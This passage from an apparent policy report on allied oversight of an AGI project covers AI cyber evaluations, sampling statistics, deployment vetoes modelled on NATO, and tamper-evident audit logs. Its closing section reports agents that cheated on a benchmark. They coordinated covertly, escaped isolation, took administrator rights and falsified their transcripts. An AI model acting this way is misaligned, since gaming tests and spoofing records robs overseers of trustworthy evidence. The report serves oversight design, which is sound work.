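- A router error let the agents disguise their connections as internal ones. They could reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines that face outwards, so they began closer to the goal than AISI intended.
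- No security team watched the network or responded to attacks, which means the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well inside the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems.
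- The goal was narrow, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

Most of these conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-defended company. Others may have made it harder, and AISI says that a better program around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. It therefore regards them as "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a warning from Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and said in the NCSC's companion post, quoted by Help Net Security, that the newest models could "perhaps likely" break into some British networks unaided.

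AISI plans to fix the router error and test agents from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that using both positions should separate a model's ability to get in from what it can do afterwards. AISI has warned that models could overtake new simulations before it finishes building them. An allied institute with only old simulations would learn little about the newest models.

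### What a clean result is worth

A successful attack is strong evidence of ability because, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a model that completes a task can certainly do at least that much. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are also some evidence of reliability. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all 12.

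A test in which nothing bad happens is much weaker evidence. If a model attacks outsiders in one run in a hundred, an institute that did 122 independent runs, as many as AISI did in July, would have about a 29 per cent chance (0.99^122) of seeing no attack.

The same arithmetic can show how common a behaviour might be when evaluators have not seen it. If p is its true rate and n the number of independent runs, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the runs leave possible at 95 per cent confidence:

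p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 122 clean runs, p is about 2.4 per cent. Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

| Runs with no bad behaviour | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 behaviour | Highest rate still possible at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 91 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 43 | 65 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| 122 | 29 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| 299 | 5 per cent | 1 per cent |

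In the July runs, five of the seven models took none of the 19 actions. But those five shared only 44 runs, about nine each, which is too few to rule out misbehaviour in more than a quarter of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one run of 35. If that was its true rate, AISI would have had a 75 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour in ten runs.

The formula holds only if runs are independent and resemble the use that worries the ally. Neither condition was fully met in July, because some agents used accounts that others had left behind, and the agents were working on hacking challenges with their filters off. Repeating one task hundreds of times also measures behaviour only on that task. An institute could spread its runs over many tasks, but it would then learn less about each.

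An institute needs 299 independent runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in one run in a hundred. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $50,000 and take about four days with fifty agents working at once. For a behaviour that occurs in one run in a thousand, the institute would need nearly 3,000 runs, costing about $500,000. At that rate, a million uses of the model would produce the behaviour about a thousand times. A government can afford either set of runs, so the agreement should specify how many runs the host must allow, and how many at once.

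The evaluators also need to read the transcripts. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut may pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so even a success needs checking. Reading thousands of transcripts is slow, and AISI used automated scanning alongside expert review to examine the July runs.

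### How the check can fail

The tested model may not be the one the project uses. From 10 to 13 November, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The public version has more safeguards, and a project's staff might use a version with fewer. Further training can also change a model's abilities within weeks. In April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the cyber range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. By May, a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain that difference. But AISI reports that the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed that range. Comparing hashes of the weights can show that the model has changed, but someone then has to test it again.

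An institute with too little time may underestimate a slow model. If AISI had stopped every Zero Energy run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes as failures. Computing limits have the same effect: in April, AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt, and its results were still improving when it reached the limit. Infobae notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also solve Zero Energy with more time, more computing or a different set-up. An evaluator should therefore report the limits alongside the score, and the agreement could let the institute extend any test in which the model is still making progress.

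Models may also behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them.

Another weakness is that AISI can test a closed model only if the developer offers it. AISI can test a Chinese open model such as Kimi K3 without asking the developer, because anyone can download the weights, and it has done so jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It cannot do the same with an unreleased American model, and may not even know that the model exists. The United States could also stop offering models altogether, as it briefly did in 2026.

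The institute's own choices can also leave gaps. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models. That was a sensible use of a small staff, but an AGI project might also build narrower systems that fall outside this focus, such as one that writes code for the project's own research. By December, AISI had published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, although it plans to test models from other laboratories.

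Allies could reduce this risk by asking for a register of models. The host would record the hash and a one-line description of every model that was trained with more than an agreed amount of computation or that more than a few staff could use. The institute would choose which of these models to test, and could ask for any of them at short notice. The host could still leave a model off the register, but that would break a written rule, and reviewers who later found the model in a log or on a server would have clear evidence of the breach.

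## Giving allies a say in deployment decisions

An allied institute could find a serious danger in a model and still have no influence over what the project does with it. Its influence depends on which decisions the host must bring to its allies and what the allies can do in response.

### Decisions and forms of say

Allies would care about five decisions by the host: starting a large training run; letting its own staff or AI agents use the model for real work (the first internal deployment); releasing the model to outside customers or agencies through an interface; publishing the weights, after which anyone can copy them; and letting armed forces or intelligence services use the model in their operations. The order can vary, because a military unit might be the first user, and staff can use a model while it is still being trained.

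The allies' say can also take several forms. The powers to be informed, to delay and to refuse, described earlier, correspond to notice, a waiting period and a veto. A veto might belong to a single ally or require the agreement of a set number of them. With consultation, the host must hear the allies' views before deciding but can ignore them. In a vote, the allies' votes count towards the result, but the allies can be outvoted.

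An agreement also has to settle what happens if an ally does not answer. A waiting period runs out whether or not anyone replies. A veto can require the host to get signed consent from each ally, or it can let the host go ahead unless an ally objects by a deadline. If an ally's cabinet cannot agree or an attacker has cut the communication lines, the host stays blocked under the consent rule but can go ahead under the deadline rule.

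### When "deployment" covers only outside release

A right to be consulted before deployment can be worth nothing if the host defines "deployment" narrowly. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, an American company called OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AISI before deployment, but has defined deployment as external deployment only. In early 2027 it decides not to release a powerful model called Agent-2 and uses it for AI research instead. By March, 200,000 copies of the next model, Agent-3, are writing code inside the company. By May, the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, but London "remains in the dark", even though OpenBrain has not broken its agreement.

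In July, outside evaluators get one week with Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker model, before its public release. Washington waits until August to give its Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) limited access to Agent-3, which it does to build goodwill in case of a conflict. By then, the scenario's AI systems have sped up American research from about four times the normal pace to about 25 times. The scenario is fictional and isn't evidence of how likely these events are, but it illustrates how a host could exclude an ally for months without breaking a promise.

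If Britain replaced its voluntary testing arrangements with a legal duty, the law would have to specify whether testing covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Allies would need to settle the same question, since a host could clear a model as a chatbot and later give it control of a data centre.

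The Frontier Act, a bill from representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the US government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic danger, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. For a US project, that is Washington, so allies would hear of such a risk only if their own agreement required it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that governments could offer developers energy and better security in return for transparency about internal systems, and allies with something to offer could propose a similar exchange.

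Under a better definition, deployment would begin when anyone uses the model for work other than training or testing it, or when the model gains permission to change the project's own code or systems. The host could still describe large-scale use as testing, so the agreement could also limit the number of copies running at once. Agent-3 would have exceeded even a limit of 100,000 copies.

A right that applies only to the first deployment would not cover later changes from continuous training. In the scenario, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so the model that staff use in June is far more capable than the one they began with. The agreement could make each clearance expire after a set amount of further training, or when the model's scores on agreed tests rise by a set amount.

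### NATO's Nuclear Planning Group

NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, has dealt with a similar problem since the 1950s. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) explains that the United States keeps an estimated 100 nuclear bombs in five allied countries and that only the United States can authorise their release. The allies therefore live with the risks of weapons they do not control.

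In the 1950s American officials told allies little about the nuclear weapons in NATO's war plans. According to *A nuclear education* (Sayle, 2020), the officials gradually concluded that this lack of information caused some of the alliance's main tensions. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, decided that teaching the allies about nuclear weapons would serve American interests better than keeping them uninformed.

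According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, ministers founded the group in December 1966, and seven defence ministers held its first meeting in April 1967. Until 1979, four countries had permanent seats and the others took turns in the remaining three. Today every ally except France belongs, and the group decides by consensus. Ministers discuss policy, doctrine, plans, exercises, and the safety and security of the weapons, and they can do so without knowing how to build a warhead. The United States chairs the senior group of officials that advises them.

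The historian Andreas Lutsch thinks the group gave allies real influence over doctrine. In *The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO* (2016), he cites the group's 1969 guidelines on the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. The negotiations exposed disagreements, but allies without nuclear weapons learned from the process and reached a compromise with Washington. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, told the group that year that front-line countries would leave the decision to others if they had thought the problem through in peacetime and agreed in principle on what to do. Lutsch considers the compromise a core part of European confidence in American protection. His claim is about how allies felt, and he was arguing for more consultation, so it is weaker evidence that Washington would have acted differently in a war.

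Allies have sometimes favoured less caution than the United States. Before NATO decided in 1979 to place missiles in Europe that could hit the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany had pushed a reluctant United States to do so. Allies with a say in an AGI project might press for faster development if they feared that a rival was ahead.

The group had little to do with the decision to use a weapon. Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, finds that its role was peacetime planning. In wartime, NATO's commanders would have sent requests to the member governments, which would have given their views to the nuclear powers if time allowed. The nuclear powers would then have decided. The 1962 Athens Guidelines promised consultation "time and circumstances permitting", which a 1985 US Senate report took to mean that consultation was not mandatory.

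Allies repeatedly sought a greater say over the use of NATO's nuclear weapons. In 1962 NATO's secretary general proposed weighted voting, which the United States rejected. In 1968 the alliance sent its members a questionnaire about consultation procedures, and only Washington chose not to answer. American officials also opposed a Canadian and British suggestion to give the allied council a veto after the president had released a weapon. The allies did win a promise that the views of the countries most directly affected would carry "special weight", though none of these countries gained a formal veto. They were the countries on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapon, and those that supplied the warhead or the means of delivery.

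NATO's official position now gives allies more say. A 2022 factsheet says that a nuclear mission needs explicit approval from the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Majnemer doubts that this amounts to a veto. Allies that host no bombs could refuse to refuel aircraft or suppress air defences for an unapproved mission, but American forces could do that work themselves.

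A planning group for an AGI project could follow the part of this record that worked best. Before a particular model exists, allies and the host could agree on guidelines for which test results would delay its use, which military purposes would need consultation, and who would speak for each government. The group would need summaries of test results but no weights or training methods. The NPG's consultation has never been tested, because NATO has never had to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. But an AGI project would make deployment decisions every few months, so allies would soon see whether the host was following the guidelines.

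### Dual keys and written consent

Under a dual-key arrangement, a weapon can fire only if personnel from two countries each act. The Jupiter missiles in Italy worked this way from 1960 to 1963. In 1962, Italy also negotiated a written agreement that the United States would use any nuclear weapon stationed there only with the consent of both governments. However, the weapons other than the Jupiters had no Italian key, so Italy could not physically prevent the United States from using them without its consent.

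An older consent clause had the same weakness. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against other countries without each other's consent. American officials told Britain of the decision to bomb Japan, and Britain did not object. Michaels considers it debatable whether an objection would have changed the decision.

Canada accepted a written exception to joint authorisation of nuclear use. In 1963 Lester Pearson, soon to be prime minister, assured the public that under a nuclear sharing agreement "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch". The agreement that followed required both governments to authorise nuclear use, with consultation "where practical". In 1965 the two governments listed emergencies in which the American-led air defence command could act without Canada, including a Soviet attack on North America or on another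 NATO country.

In 1983 British ministers considered asking for a second key to American cruise missiles, but dropped the idea, partly because it would suggest that they had lost confidence in the United States. However, the plan was to move the missiles to firing areas outside their bases, and this required help from national authorities. The 1985 Senate report called this an "effective potential veto". Italy has a similar potential veto over the bombs at Ghedi air base, where Italian crews would deliver them, but not over those at Aviano, where the crews are American.

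In each case, the allies had the most control where they performed a step the Americans could not easily do without. An AGI project on American soil, with American staff and machines, would contain few such steps unless the designers added them. For example, an ally could run some of the data centres, or hold part of a cryptographic key that the project needs to start a new model.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

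Forethought's January 2026 proposal, Intelsat for AGI, combines votes with controls of this kind. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would fund it, hire one or more companies to develop the AI, and ban frontier training outside it. A US-led project could adopt the voting rules and controls without the joint ownership.

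The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. A further 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have stopped training frontier models and have not attacked members. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, but companies would have no votes.

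Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Forethought argues that the United States would probably not join on worse terms. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the developer, setting limits on the AI's goals, deciding when to deploy a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

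The list of major decisions does not mention military use or the start of a training run. Forethought's draft treaty defines "safe", "secure", "beneficial" and "AGI", but not "deploy", so the United States could use its ordinary majority to decide that internal use does not count as deployment, as OpenBrain does in the scenario.

#### Counting the votes

If every share carried a vote, the United States, with 52 per cent, would need nearly 15 more points to reach two-thirds. The other founders hold exactly 15, so all eight would have to agree unless Washington found votes elsewhere.

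But shares owned by companies drop out of the count. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 votes would remain:

52 / 77 = 67.5 per cent

The United States would then reach the two-thirds threshold alone if other countries bought no more than one of the 23 points, because 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78. It would also reach the threshold alone on the first day, before anyone had bought any of those shares, if the rules counted only shares already owned.

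The result could be even more lopsided. Forethought describes influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members in good standing would have no votes, although it does not say so directly. The table shows the American share under each reading.

| Who buys the 23 per cent | Do countries in good standing vote? | Total votes | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0 per cent |
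| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5 per cent |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8 per cent |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6 per cent |

If countries in good standing have no votes, the United States passes alone unless other countries buy more than 11 of the 23 points.

That leaves the founders' consent as the only reliable check. Six of the nine must agree, so the United States needs five of the other eight, and any four can block a decision. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought includes for their place in the chip supply chain, could block one together, as could the four other Five Eyes countries.

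Forethought includes this condition in its main proposal, but the voting clause of its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that clause, the United States could release a model's weights or amend the treaty against the wishes of every other founder. The omission may be a drafting mistake, because Forethought says it wants meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions. A negotiator who copied the draft would lose those constraints. The negotiator could restore the founders' consent and also require 67 of the 100 equity points, whoever holds them, so that company purchases could never lower the threshold.

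#### Kill switches and split weights

The proposal would also put half the data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. These would protect the allies if the United States tried to take over the project after creating AGI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might not accept this, and suggests a milder version in which each founding country owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own.

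A kill switch is a crude way to object to one deployment, because it also stops all the harmless work on the same machines. If every founding government could use it alone, each would in effect have a veto over the whole project, and a hacker who broke into one government's system might be able to shut everything down.

Forethought also proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing the key among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to decrypt them. It suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In a simple version that requires two people, the secret number is marked on the vertical axis of a graph, a sloping line is drawn through it at random, and each person gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the number, but a single point leaves every value possible. Requiring six people takes a curve that can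 only be determined from six points, so five founders who pooled their parts would learn nothing about the key.

This arrangement would not suit a host that insists on sole control of the weights, because six of the eight other founders could decrypt them without the United States. Washington could ask for a rule that decryption always requires its own part of the key and five others. The allies would also have less control after the first decryption. A chip needs decrypted weights to run a model, so whoever controls the machine might keep a copy and restart the model without asking. The split key would therefore work best alongside the sealed computation described earlier.

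Forethought calls the plan a work in progress. Its author has since become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended. That doubt is about developing AGI jointly, so it is not a reason to reject the voting rules as a model for oversight.

### The emergency objection

The United States opposed allied vetoes over NATO's use of nuclear weapons because they could stop it from acting in time. An American position paper from 1969 warned that an enemy must not be able to paralyse the decision by destroying one channel of consultation. According to Majnemer, a threat to use the weapons also deters an enemy less when more governments have to agree.

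A project's leaders could make the same argument. They might want to use a new model at once to stop a cyberattack on a power grid, or fear that a rival will overtake them while allied cabinets debate. A veto with no deadline is hard to defend during a cyberattack. Any rule should also let the host stop or restrict a model on its own, and require agreement only to start or expand its use.

A time-limited delay may keep most of the benefit. Suppose allies have 14 days after notice of a first internal deployment. At the pace of the British cyber tests, fifty agents would need about four days to search for behaviour that occurs in one run in a hundred. That would leave ten days to read transcripts, question staff and press the host to change its plan. Searching for behaviour that occurs in one run in a thousand would take fifty agents more than five weeks, but nearly 300 agents could finish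 in a week.

How much of the benefit remains depends on why the host would make a bad decision. If it has overlooked a danger, two weeks of independent testing could reveal it, and the host would probably want to fix the problem. If it knows the danger and accepts the risk, a delay only postpones the deployment, although it gives allies time to object publicly or raise the matter with Congress. Only a veto could stop such a host, and the NATO record suggests that a veto that exists only on paper might not be enough.

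Delaying the deployment of one new model also sets a project back less than halting research would, because researchers can continue with the older models. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China is two months behind in August 2027, so a two-week halt to all American research would use up nearly a quarter of the US lead, and four such halts would use up almost all of it. Forethought counts the ability to pause for a few months during rapid progress as one of the main attractions of a joint project.

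For real emergencies, the agreement could borrow Canada's list of exceptions. The host could skip the wait if it needed the model against an attack in progress, provided it told the allies within a day and used the model only for that task. The permission could lapse after a week unless the host began the normal procedure. Without an expiry date, the host could stretch the exception to cover ordinary use. Officials might also exaggerate an emergency to get approval. During a NATO exercise in 1968, one participant saw staff officers trying to make the military situation look desperate enough for leaders to approve nuclear use.

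In NATO's exercises, requests took so long to reach governments that commanders began sending a warning message before the formal request. An AGI project could similarly alert allies when a model in training first exceeds an agreed score, so that evaluators are ready when the waiting period begins. NATO also often used stand-ins for senior politicians, which made the exercises a poor guide to how real leaders would decide, so allied ministers should take part in at least one rehearsal themselves.

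### Matching the right to the decision

The strength of an allied right over a decision could depend on how easily the host can reverse that decision and how urgent it is likely to be. No proposal discussed here assigns allies rights over all five decisions, so the pairings in the table are an inference from the precedents.

| Decision | Suitable right | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Notice of its size and purpose | Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet |
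| First internal deployment | Waiting period with testing | Serious dangers can begin here, and the host can still withdraw the model |
| Outside release | Consultation, and a new wait if the model or its safeguards have changed | Evaluators may already have tested the model, and the host can cut off users |
| Release of weights | Veto by an agreed number of allies | Nobody can recall the copies |
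| Military use | Consultation on general rules, and consent for operations from an ally's territory | Single operations may be secret and urgent |

The host would give up little by granting allies a veto over releasing the weights, because the project exists partly to keep them secret and publishing them seems unlikely to solve any emergency. The host may more strongly resist a waiting period for internal deployment, where it would gain most from speed.

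Some allies may want less of a say than the table offers. In the mid-1950s, Danish officials worried that if the public knew Denmark could influence nuclear decisions, people would press the government to oppose any use of nuclear weapons. A small country might likewise prefer consultation to a vote on a military deployment, because voting would make it share the blame. The agreement could let each ally choose, as long as abstaining does not count as consent.

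Requiring an ally's consent for operations from its territory follows NATO's idea of special weight. It would cover cases such as a cyberattack launched through a data centre in that country. Allies should expect the host to qualify its promise to seek consent. In 1960 Norway asked that allies use no atomic weapon against targets on its territory without its approval. The American general commanding NATO forces in Europe replied that commanders would obtain approval "to the maximum practicable extent". An ally that receives a similar answer could ask the host to list the circumstances in which approval would be impracticable.

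## Giving allies access to audit logs

Notice periods and vetoes help allies only if allies can find out whether the host has respected them. If the host promises 14 days' notice before its staff use a new model, an ally needs to know when the staff began using it. The ally can learn that date from a record of the model's use, but not from testing the model.

### What each log could show

An AGI project would probably keep five kinds of log for its own security. No proposal discussed here describes what allies could learn from each, so the table's entries are inferred from the claims allies would want to confirm.

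| Log | What it records | What it could show an ally | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Each time an account opens, copies or moves a weights file | Whether anyone took a copy off the approved machines | Copying by a route without logging, such as a stolen disk |
| Training runs | Start, end, size and the hash of the finished model | Whether each model in use came from a declared run | Runs on undeclared machines |
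| Model use | Which model answered which account, and when | When internal use began and how many copies ran | The user's real purpose |
| Agent actions | Commands, changes to files and new permissions | Whether agents broke rules or altered the project's own systems | Actions outside the recording software |
| Approvals | Who approved what, when and on what evidence | Whether the named people decided before the event | Decisions that people made in conversation |

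Comparing the logs can reveal problems that reading each one separately would miss. Suppose the approvals log shows that the project's board cleared a model on 10 March, but the use log shows staff giving it work on 3 March. Together, these entries reveal a week of unapproved use. A model hash that appears in the use log but in no training record suggests an undeclared run. To hide either problem, the host would have to falsify several logs consistently, which is harder if separate teams keep them.

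The use log covers only the machines the project monitors, so a copy of the model running elsewhere would not appear in it. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a data centre well enough that weights cannot leave it, then monitoring it closely. If the log of access to weights shows that no copy has left, the centre's use log should cover every use of the model.

### How a fingerprint exposes later changes

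Because the host writes these logs, an ally will worry that its staff might edit them after something goes wrong. A tamper-evident log exposes such edits by chaining its entries with hashes.

1. The logging system writes each entry with the time, the account, the action and the hash of the previous entry.
2. It computes a hash of the whole new entry, including the earlier hash. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.
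3. Every hour, the system sends the latest hash, which serves as a fingerprint of the whole log, to each ally.
4. When reviewers visit, they run the host's log through a machine they trust and compute the chain again.
5. If the result matches the fingerprint they hold, nobody has changed, removed or inserted an earlier entry since the host sent it.

A toy example shows how changing one log entry affects the later codes. Suppose each entry is a number, and the host computes its code by tripling the previous code, adding the entry and keeping the last two digits. The starting code is zero. Entries of 12, 45 and 8 give the codes 12, 81 and 51, and the ally stores 51. If the host later changes 45 to 40, the codes become 12, 76 and 36, and the last no longer matches the ally's copy. The host could hide the change by also changing 8 to 23, which brings the final code back to 51. With a modern hash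 function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

An ally can store a log's fingerprint without learning what the log contains. A typical fingerprint is 64 characters long, however long the log is. Adding a random number to each entry stops the ally from guessing an entry and testing the guess against the fingerprint. The host can also prove that one entry belongs to the log without showing the others, because the system hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains. For a log of a million entries, the host would show the entry and 20 hashes.

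A matching fingerprint proves only that the log entries have not changed since the host sent the fingerprint. It cannot show that the system recorded every event. If an engineer copies the weights on a server that has no logging, the fingerprint will still match. It will also match if an entry was false when the host recorded it.

Allies can close some of the gaps. With hourly fingerprints, the host has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries, so more frequent fingerprints would be safer. By comparing the fingerprints they receive, allies would discover if the host was keeping two versions of the log and sending them different fingerprints. The system can also write a routine entry every minute so that any shutdown leaves a visible break.

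The agreement should state in advance how to treat a break in the logs. Baker and colleagues note that when a state refuses to cooperate with verification, governments can presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a procedural breach. Allies could treat an unexplained missing hour of logs the same way. To find events the system never recorded, they would need separate evidence, such as chip-use records or interviews with staff.

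### The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program

The closest working precedent for letting foreign officials review an American agency's logs is a US Treasury counter-terrorism programme. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Treasury began ordering SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, to hand over messages stored in the United States. Treasury analysts search them for people linked to terrorism. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), SWIFT kept identical copies in Europe and the United States until the end of 2009, then split its storage into two zones. The Treasury then needed a deal with the European Union to continue the programme. The European Parliament rejected the first version but accepted a revised one, which took effect on 1 August 2010.

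Under the treaty set out in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 July 2010 on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010), the EU police agency Europol must confirm that an American request is as narrow as possible before SWIFT sends any data from Europe. The US Treasury must store the data separately, use it only against terrorism and refrain from data mining. It may run a search only if it already has evidence of a link to terrorism, and it must log that evidence with the search.

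Independent overseers may review every search as it happens or afterwards, ask for more justification, and block any that appear to break the rules. The European Commission appoints one of them, but the United States must agree to the choice and grant a security clearance. SWIFT had appointed three others at the time of the 2022 report. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Questions and Answers* also describes the overseers' power to block searches.

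The treaty also requires regular joint reviews in which a European team examines a random sample of searches. The team must include representatives of two data protection authorities. Either side can suspend the treaty immediately if the other breaks it, or end it with six months' notice. The preamble states that the treaty sets no precedent for other data arrangements, so allies could copy its design but not claim that Washington had already accepted the principle.

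The sixth joint review covered the three years to November 2021:

| Searches | Number | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Run by Treasury analysts | 29,807 | 100 per cent |
| Checked by the overseers | 29,807 | 100 per cent |
| Queried by the overseers | 697 | 2.3 per cent |
| Blocked by the overseers | 114 | 0.4 per cent |
| Sampled by the European review team | 20 | 0.07 per cent |

The overseers checked most searches as they happened and the rest within one working day. The Treasury withheld all results until the overseers had finished. They considered the search terms too broad in all 114 blocked searches. A low rate of blocking could mean that analysts followed the rules or that the overseers were lenient, and the figures alone cannot show which.

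The EU review team concluded after the system's first six months that the United States had implemented all the relevant terms, and in 2022 the European Commission called the oversight mechanism effective. However, the Commission had negotiated the agreement, and the joint reviews do not make a political judgement on it.

The sample in the sixth review was too small to add much. The team found no violations in the 20 searches it sampled, but by the formula for clean test runs, this result is compatible with violations in up to 14 per cent of searches, or about 4,000 in all. A random sample of 20 would have had only a 7 per cent chance of including any of the 114 searches that the overseers blocked. The overseers' own checks are stronger evidence because they covered every search.

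The review also had several weaknesses. The Treasury withheld some details of the sampled searches because investigations were continuing. European reviewers had to sign non-disclosure agreements with criminal or civil penalties, and could read certain documents only on Treasury premises. The Treasury read the report before publication to identify sensitive material. Most of the team had done the previous review, so it skipped a visit to the overseers' offices and a demonstration of a search. The Commission maintains that secrecy did not hamper the work.

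Deleting data proved harder than logging searches. The Treasury must delete unopened SWIFT messages within five years. In September 2020, it discovered that it had kept some for too long because staff had accidentally saved them while moving data between storage systems. Independent auditors had watched the move. The Treasury deleted the messages a week later, and the auditors confirmed that analysts could not have searched them. The five-year limit does not cover messages that analysts have opened, even for a few seconds, and the review team received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes those.

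Europol has a conflict of interest because it checks American requests for data but also receives almost half of the programme's leads. European requests for American searches rose from 15 in the first six months to 508 in the latest three-year period. The Commission stressed that Europol must keep its cooperation with the Treasury separate from its checks. If an allied government received valuable services from an AGI project, its reviewers might similarly hesitate to block anything.

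The overseers also see only the searches made within the programme, so they rely on American assurances that no other US agency obtains European bank messages in some other way. The Treasury told the reviewers that no part of the US government had collected such messages from SWIFT in the EU outside the agreement since 2010, but the reviewers could not confirm this from the search logs.

An AGI project could copy the programme's best feature, the rule that an overseer reads the stated reason for a search before anyone receives the result. Overseers handled about 40 searches per working day, a manageable load for four people. In an AGI project, requests to move weights, switch off a monitor or give agents new permissions might be rare enough to review in the same way. A team that size could not review everything the agents do.

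### What the Hugging Face records revealed

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested how much outsiders can learn from the records of AI agents. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into that way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation.

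METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for two days from 29 July. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in the evidence, OpenAI invited the team back for two more visits in August. It then supplied every transcript from the period that mentioned the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The team also received 1.2 million entries from the board, spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

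METR used these records to reconstruct much of what had happened. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent coordinated much of the early work by sending hundreds of assignments to others. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so they could fool it. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and wrong.

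The agents also tried to falsify the records. They wrongly believed the scoring program would read their transcripts, so some broke out of their isolated environment and replaced part of the software that carried out their commands. The transcript could then show one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, a command that should have returned REAL returned SPOOFTEST. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All were obvious small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler false entries.

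If OpenAI had given an outsider a fingerprint of each transcript, the fingerprints would still have matched the transcripts, because the entries were already false when the system wrote them. The host would need to record agents' actions on a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out. Regular fingerprints held outside the company could also have shown whether the older entries had changed.

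METR tested how complete its records were by choosing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. But its transcripts covered only a little over 90 per cent of that activity, partly because resets had erased pieces of them. Allied reviewers could run a similar check by choosing 100 transfers from a network log and checking that each appears in the log of access to weights.

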